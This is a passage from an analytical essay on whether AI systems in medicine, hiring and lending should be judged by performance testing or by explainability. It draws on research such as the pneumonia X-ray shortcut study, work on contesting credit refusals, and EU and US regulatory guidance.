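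Mukundan and colleagues think no single accuracy threshold can suit every use, so regulators have to set error limits case by case, preferably before testing. The limit determines how large the test must be. Suppose a pneumonia detector may miss at most 5% of cases, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that it meets this limit. A detector that misses exactly 5% of cases has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n cases in a row, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. A hospital therefore needs 59 pneumonia cases if the detector misses none, or 93 if it misses one. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, finding 59 cases takes about 5,900 X-rays.

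If the limit applies to women and men separately, the hospital needs that many cases of each. A detector that misses 2% of cases in men and 10% in women could pass a combined test if most of the patients were men.

Monitoring needs equally definite rules. Mukundan and colleagues would have the institution list the changes that require a new test, such as a new model version or patient group, and name the person who can suspend the system. They would also have it decide in advance how to reconsider past decisions if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

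### The X-ray model that recognised hospitals

A well-known medical case shows how a model can pass an ordinary test by taking a shortcut. People often say that an X-ray model picked up the word "portable". Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word could be a clue that someone is sick without being a sign of pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a broader problem, which was that a model could use the hospital itself as a clue.

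Researchers trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

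Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so knowing the hospital was almost enough to do well. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. In a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH about 73% of the time, and the model ranks them correctly. About 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital, and its ranking is no better than chance. That gives an AUC of roughly 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, and the researchers measured 0.861 for such a model. They also trained networks to recognise the hospital, which were right more than 99.9% of the time for both NIH and Mount Sinai.

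The test in Indiana exposed the problem, but the researchers could have found it with data from the first two hospitals alone. When they tested the same model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Most of its advantage in the combined test came from distinguishing between the hospitals.

Testing at one other hospital can also miss a fault. A model trained only at Mount Sinai did significantly worse at NIH, where its AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717. In Indiana its AUC was 0.756, which was not a statistically significant difference from Mount Sinai. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop. Even a model that caught all 39 would not have met the 5% limit in the earlier example, because there were too few cases.

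Explanations can help find the cause of a model's failure. Zech and colleagues used heat maps to show which areas of an image led a network to recognise a hospital, including the labels that mark a patient's left or right side. If a pneumonia model's heat map highlighted the word "portable", a radiologist might see the problem from a single image. A heat map would be less useful if the model relied on the contrast of the whole image, and it could not show how badly the model would perform at other hospitals.

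To check the cause, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This experiment gives much stronger evidence about the cause than a heat map could, and nobody had to understand the network's calculations to run it.

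### Wrong labels and changing populations

Testing at more hospitals doesn't help if the labels are wrong everywhere. Durán discusses a neural network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a score of about 95%. When its developers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original had found a real pattern in the photographs. But "criminal" meant that someone was wanted or had a conviction, so the pattern could reflect whom the police pursue, or it could reflect where the photographs came from.

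Durán says that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal because of their face, however high the score. Computational reliabilism can reject a network that does this because it counts expert knowledge as part of reliability. But an expert can only object to the use of faces after learning that the network uses them, so computational reliabilism depends on at least some knowledge of the network's inputs.

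Labels can also be accurate but unsuitable for the decision. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that was more accurate than the alternatives at predicting deaths from pneumonia, but predicted that people with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about who would die under existing care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needed care.

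London's distinction is sound, but a test on held-back records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial might have revealed it, at some risk to the patients. Doctors who could read the model might have noticed it before anyone was hurt.

Populations also change after a system has passed its tests. Monitoring can detect this only once the outcomes are known, and a lender that makes 48-month loans may wait four years for the full results. If lending rules change in the meantime, someone who can read the model may see which parts of it will stop working.

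With a chatbot, even defining the population is difficult, because what users type depends partly on the chatbot's previous answers and on the design of the page. Mukundan and colleagues therefore say that an average benchmark score cannot serve as a guarantee unless the developer can justify treating the benchmark as representative of real conversations. They think narrower uses are easier to test. If a chatbot summarises medical records, for example, testers can check whether it has turned a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy".

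### Good predictions and worse decisions

Buijsman's main objection is that when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's advice, the system's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of that decision. People may ignore good advice or accept bad advice without checking it. In one experiment, recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than recruiters with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

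Supporters of testing can reply that regulators should test the person and the system together. London's call for trials that measure patients' health is consistent with this. Mukundan and colleagues add that such a trial supports only the combination of model, staff and working methods it tested, not the model alone. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate but explainable system. But based on the experiments, Buijsman doubts that better results will be easy to achieve when people can only follow or reject the system's answer.

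Buijsman also argues that black boxes are harder to correct. Testing may show that a system makes mistakes but not why it makes them, and people need to know its reasoning to dispute it. Sometimes the cause is easy to guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light because of its shape and colour. Most faults have less obvious causes, and Buijsman expects explanations to allow more precise repairs, while admitting that this may be partly wishful thinking. Engineers have few ways to change a neural network other than retraining it on different data, and changing its internal parts can have unexpected effects.

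The X-ray study gives some support to both sides. The researchers had to find out why the model failed before they could correct the imbalance in the training data, but they found out by experiment. Buijsman would avoid opaque systems only when their output is close to the final decision. A doctor or judge could still use one for part of the work, as long as they could explain their decision without referring to it.

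## The case that people are owed explanations however accurate the system is

An employer or lender using an accurate system may refuse someone a job or a loan without telling them which rule they failed to meet. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that powerful institutions owe people an explanation in such cases. *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases this right on "informed self-advocacy", which covers people's ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes.

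In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that the city used to rate teachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. They didn't know what the model rewarded, so they couldn't have changed their teaching to suit it, and they had no way to show that their scores were wrong.

Vredenburgh argues that the right to an explanation applies only to institutions that have power over people and that people cannot reasonably avoid, which would include welfare offices and probably most lenders. The right must also protect people better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. One alternative is to give people evidence of wrongdoing, for example from audits, without explaining the decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service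 jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that information.

Evidence was enough for Behm, but Vredenburgh doubts it would have been enough for someone whose father was not a lawyer. Most applicants would not know whether an employer could defend using the test, so they need to hear why the employer thinks it is relevant. The case also supports Vredenburgh's proposal to give applicants free expert help.

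To plan, people need to know the rule and what generally helps someone satisfy it. A lender might say that it favours people with low debts relative to their income, because they are more likely to repay. Vredenburgh prefers general causes like this to counterfactual explanations, partly because acting on general causes makes people better borrowers rather than just improving their scores from the model.

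### Rules that people can read but not judge

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that explanations matter mainly because they let people judge whether a decision has an acceptable basis. They distinguish inscrutable models, which people cannot follow, from "nonintuitive" ones, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they make sense. Suppose a lender's model lowers the score of anyone who applies after midnight. The rule is easy to understand, but few people could say whether it reflects a real risk, an accident in the data or a prejudice against shift workers.

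People usually rely on intuition to judge whether a rule is justified. Intuition works for obviously good or bad rules, but it is less help with the patterns nobody would have guessed, which are part of what makes machine learning valuable. For such patterns, Selbst and Barocas want records of how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. An interpretable model would therefore not be enough, since even a four-line rule list can contain a rule nobody can defend.

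A low error rate doesn't answer either argument. An applicant can't learn from it what to do next time, and it gives her little to contest the decision with, since the figure is the same for every applicant. A model can also be accurate because it uses information it shouldn't. If employers discriminate against a group, its members may default more often, and a lender could improve its predictions by penalising membership of the group.

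The Australian government's automated search for welfare overpayments assumed that people had earned their yearly income evenly through the year. As a result, seasonal workers who had rightly claimed benefits in the weeks without work received debt notices. Anyone who knew this general rule could spot the mistake without seeing the code or asking officials about their motives.

A neural network may have no rule that anyone can state so simply. Vredenburgh suggests letting the complex model decide and explaining its decisions with a simpler model that gives similar outputs. But Vredenburgh also says explanations must be true to be useful, and the simpler model is open to Babic and Cohen's complaint about post-hoc methods.

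### The right of access in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone and that seriously affect people. Where it allows such decisions, Article 22 generally lets the person demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information that meant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors in its model. Those weights can mislead, since a model may give income half the overall weight and still refuse a particular person because of her credit history.

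The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave a fuller answer in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the agency assessed her creditworthiness automatically. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the agency had to do in practice.

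The CJEU ruled that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The German press release on the case, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (CJEU, 2025), says the explanation must enable her to understand and contest the decision.

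Companies cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrecy. They must submit the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out explaining a simpler stand-in for the model without checking that the two agree.

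### Credit refusals in Europe and the United States

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a more specific right to an explanation. The directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks and how it affected the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

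Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. In Europe, someone in Behm's position could rely on it. Górski thinks refused borrowers cannot, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the right, and the credit directive already provides it.

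American lenders have to give reasons too, but the reasons can be very brief. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the regulation's official commentary says the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. A notice can say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

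If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. Selbst and Barocas think that these two American laws and the GDPR deal almost entirely with inscrutability. A notice that lists "length of residence", for example, names the factor but doesn't explain why a lender should care about it.

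### Three meanings of a correct decision

These laws assume that an explanation helps people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested that assumption mathematically by working out what someone refused a loan could prove with common types of explanation. They judge the lender only by its own aims and tolerance for risk, so the applicant does not have to argue for different ones.

In one of their examples, from the German loan records described earlier, a decision tree refused a borrower who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks. The tree would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382 marks, 38 more than she did.

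Whether the refusal was correct depends on the standard. Let y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. The lender wants to lend to people who repay, so the normatively correct decision is

d* = y.

("Normatively" refers here to the lender's own aim, whether or not it is a good one.) Nobody knows y in advance, so the lender sets a limit τ on the chance of repayment. If x is her true data and p(x) is the share of people with that data who repay, the epistemically correct decision is

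d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

The lender doesn't know p(x) either, and its records may contain mistakes. It has only a model's estimate p̂ and the data on file x̃, so the actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the limit for lending is a 50% chance of repayment, and 60% of people with the borrower's true data repay. The epistemically correct decision is to lend, but the model estimates her chance at 45%, so the lender refuses. If she is one of the 40% who would default, the refusal is still normatively correct, but only by luck.

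Freiesleben and colleagues then rank what she might be able to show, from the strongest ground for reversing the refusal to the weakest.

| Level | What the borrower would show | Evidence that might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would repay | Facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data justify a loan | Wrong data on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
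| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar data | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar data | LIME, combined with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the first two give the lender a reason to change its decision about her.

### Why explanations show only that there is an error nearby

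The borrower would probably find her counterfactual absurd. Two applicants whose requests differ by only 38 marks should get the same answer, and if either deserves the loan, it should be the one asking for less. If so, the tree must be wrong about at least one of them, but its only mistake may be approving the larger loan.

An artificial example shows that this can happen. Suppose each applicant has a score x between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant with a score of 0.20 but would approve one with 0.26. The refusal is correct, but the approval would be a mistake, because the second applicant has only a 26% chance of repaying.

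LIME reveals even less. For an applicant with a score of 0.60, it would correctly report that a higher score lowers the model's estimate, when it should raise it. Yet despite the wrong estimates, everyone with a score near 0.60 should get a loan and does. In the German case, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, meaning that asking for more improved the borrower's chances. If LIME's formula fits the tree closely enough, this confirms that the tree's estimates are wrong for someone like her, but not that the tree should have approved her.

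The Anchors method looks for conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision about similar people. A smaller tree refused all 83 training applicants who wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months and whose checking accounts fell into certain categories. A loan officer might think that anyone with enough savings should get a long loan. In the training data, 29 people met the officer's condition, and ten of them also met the tree's condition for refusal. If the officer is right, the tree was wrong to refuse those ten, but this does not help a borrower without savings.

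The result for Anchors also has a limit. If the borrower is one of the ten and the officer's rule is sound, refusing her was wrong too. But she could show that from her savings and the refusal, without the Anchor.

The rules of thumb may also be mistaken. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, or to worry about a very high income that varies from month to month. Even breaking a sound rule is weak evidence against a model, because most models make errors somewhere. The performance test gives a better reason to distrust this one. The tree that refused the loan of 1,344 marks was right for 68% of the test applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. But the test doesn't show whether this borrower should have got the loan either.

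### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders provide or accept three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is evidence that the data is wrong. Suppose the borrower's file contains an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with the same name. If she can prove this, and the model approves her once the debt is removed, the lender must either reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see the data on file and have the model rerun with the corrections. A longer explanation of how the model weighs debts would not show that the debt was someone else's, although it might lead her to check.

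A lender could also tell her whether other models that predict equally well would have made the same decision. Suppose it could just as reasonably have used any of 100 models, of which 60 refuse her and 40 approve her. Whichever answer is epistemically correct, at least 40 of the models get it wrong. In general, for a model picked at random,

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse.

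The bound describes the lender's procedure before it picks a model. It does not mean that the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusing her is correct, all 60 models that refuse her are right. The models' disagreement shows that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice of model. That seems a good reason for someone to look at her application again, but not enough to grant the loan.

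She might also have relevant facts, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, that a person making the decision could consider but a model with fixed inputs can't. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

The proof works for a limit of 50% but not for every limit. Suppose a lender requires a 75% chance of repayment, and 80% of a group of applicants would repay. It approves them all and is wrong in 20% of cases. New evidence divides the group into two halves, in which 90% and 70% would repay. The lender now refuses the second half, so it is wrong in 10% of cases in the first half and 70% in the second, or 40% overall. It still benefits from the evidence. A 75% limit makes sense only if a default costs the lender three times as much as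 refusing a good customer, and at those costs its expected losses fall by a sixth. So a lender has reason to consider the job contract, even though considering it for everyone might increase the number of people it wrongly refuses.

In practice, the lender rarely has a model that includes the new fact. The borrower then has to persuade someone that the fact matters, and the two sides negotiate.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for wrong data, since the GDPR lets people see their data and have it corrected. People's right to give their point of view plausibly covers new facts. The claim about other models is weaker because it relies on a broad reading of the right to explanation and on a recital about minimising errors. Recitals do not create duties by themselves. Lenders could object that this would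 be expensive and might expose trade secrets. The researchers reply that if a lender cannot give people the means to contest a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard for contesting a decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person has evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. The borrower's 38 marks might meet that standard. She could not demand the loan, but the model's treatment of her is strange enough that she could reasonably ask a person to check it.

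In one of their examples, an applicant called Kenji learns that he would have got the job with another year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white, and this second counterfactual gives him grounds to have the decision revoked, even if he was not the best candidate. This does not conflict with Freiesleben and colleagues' results, which leave out ethical objections. A counterfactual can show that a refusal depended on something forbidden because that is a fact about the model, whereas showing that a refusal was inaccurate requires facts about the world, such as whether people like the applicant repay their loans.

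But Kenji would have to receive the right counterfactual, and the employer has good reason to tell him about the year of experience instead. Checking each forbidden characteristic separately may not be enough either. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if either her race or her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With two such characteristics there are three combinations of changes to check, and with five there are 31.

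Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find ordinary mistakes. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, she would discover the mistake, because she could see that hers was already low enough. But the bank might instead mention one of the many other changes that might have secured the mortgage. It would be easier to show her the record and ask if it was correct.

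Other errors take expertise to recognise. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him recognise the error only if he knows all this.

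Huang and Grote would let people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. Behm, for example, could have asked whether he would have got an interview with a better score on the personality test. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information. Case workers would also be expensive, and one of the main attractions of counterfactuals was that they seemed cheap and easy to understand.

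### Justification instead of explanation

Górski, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, thinks the law should require something other than technical explanations. These were designed for developers, and in earlier studies, including some of his own, lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. Górski argues that giving such explanations to consumers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies with the rules but the consumer learns nothing useful.

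Górski's alternative is a justification, which sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. A judge gives reasons that others can examine, rather than reporting the thoughts and feelings that led to the ruling. Polish judges may rely on an expert's opinion, but they cannot justify a ruling just by saying that an expert gave that opinion. Górski would hold a bank that uses a credit score to the same standard. He thinks EU law already supports this, since the credit directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic.

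A good justification would meet Selbst and Barocas's concern better than a list of weights, because it would explain why a factor ought to matter. But a bank could write a convincing justification that has little to do with why its model refused the loan. If the model penalised a borrower for her postcode and the bank's letter discusses her debts, she will dispute the wrong thing. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by logical rules that experts have written. That would make plausible letters very easy to produce. The CJEU's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" guards against misleading justifications, and suggests that a borrower needs both a faithful account of what the model did and an argument that the lender was right to rely on it.

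### Whether the right is worth its cost

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. Huang and Grote describe several other objections, including that explaining every automated decision would hold software to a higher standard than ordinary bureaucracies and businesses meet, and that many people would not understand the explanations. Critics have proposed assessing a system's effects on society instead, or having independent bodies certify that it is safe, as they do for medicines. Grote proposed this kind of certification in an earlier paper with another co-author.

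Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, while a detailed one tailored to each person would be too expensive for institutions to produce and too complicated for most people to use. Vredenburgh's compromise is to explain the general rules and provide free experts to help people apply them. Vredenburgh notes that institutions already bear similar costs. Under official British guidance, for example, employers should set clear rules of conduct and record their reasons for disciplining staff. This is a good answer to the charge of a double standard, but it doesn't show that explaining a neural network would cost as little as keeping such records.

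According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that people must be able to know how those in power govern them, and to challenge it if need be. On this view, an explanation need not be useful to every individual. An explanation of a welfare algorithm could be worthwhile if it helped a few journalists, lawyers or campaigners understand the algorithm, even if most claimants never read it.

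Huang and Grote reply to the critics by arguing that certification and studies of social effects leave the affected person with nothing to do. Even if an independent body established that a lender's model was safe and accurate on average, Aisha would still need a way to tell the bank that it had her debts wrong. Huang and Grote do not say how much money or secrecy institutions should give up to provide this.

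## The case for matching the explanation required to risk and performance

Many financial regulators take a position between Rudin's mandate and relying on tests alone. They ask for more explanation where a mistake would do more harm, and accept less where a complex model performs better and other safeguards limit that harm.

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, proposed a procedure for deciding how much explanation a system should give. Developers would first consider who wants the explanation, how much harm the system could do and what the law requires. They would then identify which technical methods could supply an explanation, and choose how much to explain after accounting for costs such as storing a record of every decision. After a crash involving a partly self-driving car, for example, investigators need to know in detail why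 the car did not slow down for a cyclist, whereas the driver only needed to know, before the crash, that the car had not noticed the cyclist.

Beaudouin and colleagues consider explanations socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender refuses 50,000 people a year and spends £4 explaining each refusal, for a total of £200,000. If one explanation in 200 leads to a mistake being corrected, and each correction is worth £1,000, the benefit is £250,000, which exceeds the cost. If only one in 500 does, the benefit is £100,000, half the cost. A lender is unlikely to know the rate in advance.

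Vredenburgh would probably object to using such a sum at all, since savings spread over thousands of customers do not give a refused applicant the reasons she is owed. The 2020 proposal partly addresses this objection because it counts legal duties as part of the context. Where the law gives people a right to an explanation, a lender must provide one even if the sum is negative.

### Four criteria and four levels in France

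The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, published a more detailed scheme for discussion in the same year. Its authors, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, proposed judging AI systems by four criteria:

- data management, which includes complying with privacy law and looking for bias in the data
- performance, in predicting outcomes and in meeting business aims
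- stability, or whether the system keeps working as customers and data change
- explainability

They think a bank usually cannot maximise all four at once, so it has to weigh performance against explainability. To help, they divided explanations into four levels.

| Level | Question it answers | How to reach it | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it work in outline? | An information sheet, or watching how outputs change with inputs | A customer whose insurer proposes a compensation payment |
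| 2. Justification | Why did it produce this result? | Simplified reasons, sometimes with counterfactuals | A customer who receives an automatic insurance quote |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Post-hoc methods and analysis of the model's structure | An auditor checking those quotes |
| 4. Replication | How can anyone prove that it works correctly? | Line-by-line review of the code, with a full analysis of the data and the model | A team validating a model that helps set a bank's capital |

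The levels describe explanations rather than models, so a bank could explain a decision tree at level 4 by setting out every branch, or at level 1 by saying only that it is a decision tree and listing its inputs. An explanation of a black box can also reach level 4, the highest. Telecom Paris' *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (2020) points out that this level aims "to identically reproduce the model's behaviour", which does not require anyone to understand a neural network's inner workings. Auditors can also test a black box on data they choose, or compare it with their own "challenger" model.

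At one bank the ACPR studied, a neural network sorted alerts about payments that might involve someone on a sanctions list and sent each to the appropriate team of reviewers. The ACPR did not ask for an explanation of the network's choices because those choices did not decide anything about a customer.

A level 4 explanation cannot fully answer the question attached to that level, because replication can confirm what a model computes but not how often it is right. The ACPR makes performance a separate criterion, so even a level 4 explanation adds to testing and does not replace it.

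The scheme may require too little explanation for customers. Telecom Paris makes this criticism, citing a Dutch court that found people had a right to understand a model even when humans checked its recommendations. The CJEU's 2025 ruling on credit scores supports the criticism. An information sheet about the algorithm would not tell a refused customer which of her data the agency had used and how, so she would need something closer to level 2.

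### When better performance can excuse a weaker explanation

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argues that strict explainability rules could keep banks from using better models. In a deep neural network, thousands of parameters interact, and nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular inputs. Some rules for capital models require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch regulators have noted that an AI model's estimate of credit risk may be unintuitive yet more accurate than a traditional model's.

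The BIS paper would therefore let financial institutions use complex models with limited explainability if those models performed better and the institutions managed the risks. The possible safeguards listed in Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* include frequent testing, continuous monitoring, data governance, human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that can halt a system. Under this approach, testing can partly make up for a missing explanation, but not the other way around.

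The amount of explanation needed depends on the use as well as the model. Summarising documents takes a complex model, but the BIS paper rates the need for explanation as low. It rates the need as high for credit decisions and for financial forecasting, even when the forecasting model is simple. So a lender could not justify an opaque credit model just because regulators accept opaque models elsewhere in the bank.

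For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest restricting complex AI to certain types of risk or applying an output floor. Under Basel III, the current international rules, the floor is 72.5% of the result from the standard formulas. If those formulas give £100 million and the bank's own models give £60 million, the bank must hold £72.5 million. The floor limits the damage from a mistake in the models even if nobody can find it. Someone whom a credit model wrongly refuses has no equivalent protection. Human review comes closest, but it depends on the reviewer noticing that something is wrong.

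### Bank guidance in the United States

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is a joint document with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

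SR 26-2 describes several parts of validation, including an assessment of whether a model's design is sound and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. A bank can assess the design of some models by examining the theory behind them. For others, the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical, so a bank could compare its black box with another model instead of explaining it. The guidance treats outcomes analysis separately, so a good explanation doesn't replace checking how many borrowers repaid.

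The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew a 2021 handbook. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook had told examiners to assess whether banks considered explainability when rating their models' risk. Separate laws still require lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, says lenders that use machine learning should also consider validating the explanation method in the setting where they will use it.

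The April guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions on a user's behalf. If a bank used a random forest to score applicants and a language model to write the refusal letters, the guidance would cover only the random forest. The regulators said they plan to ask for information about banks' use of these newer systems.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess AI systems. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, including ordinary systems. The OCC suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure, the system's freedom to act and the amount of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

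Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of many factors that a bank may consider when rating a use of AI, along with the effect on customers and whether a decision can be reversed. The amount of testing may depend on how important the use is. The OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks, so it sets no minimum for explanations or testing, but nothing in it encourages banks to offer explanations in place of tests.

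Better Markets, a nonprofit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that AI could reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that the OCC leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Better Markets (2026) had already asked for the April guidance to cover generative and agentic AI.

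The group also says that the OCC neglects the responsibility of bank boards and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The first complaint is too strong if it means that the framework ignores boards. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, boards and senior managers "may" name the people accountable for AI, which leaves the decision to the bank. The second complaint has some basis, because the OCC says banks do not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk but elsewhere suggests that their boards may establish one.

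### Stricter wording in Canada and the European Union

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, expected firms to be able to explain how an AI model arrived at an outcome in its 2023 draft guideline on model risk, E-23. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that OSFI also wanted validators to make sure the relevant people could understand the model. In Canada, explanation is therefore part of validation, alongside performance tests. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

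Canada's approach still leaves room for judgement. In earlier work with the Global Risk Institute, OSFI said the right level of explanation depended on what needed explaining, who the explanation was for, how important the use was and how complex the model was. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about models from outside suppliers. A bank that does not fully understand such a model must treat it as unfit for purpose, however well it performs.

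The EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI in many fields, including recruitment and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. It puts data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy in separate articles:

- Article 10 requires suitable training and test data, and an examination of the data for possible biases.
- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is.
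- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output correctly and being able to override it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, as well as robustness and cybersecurity.

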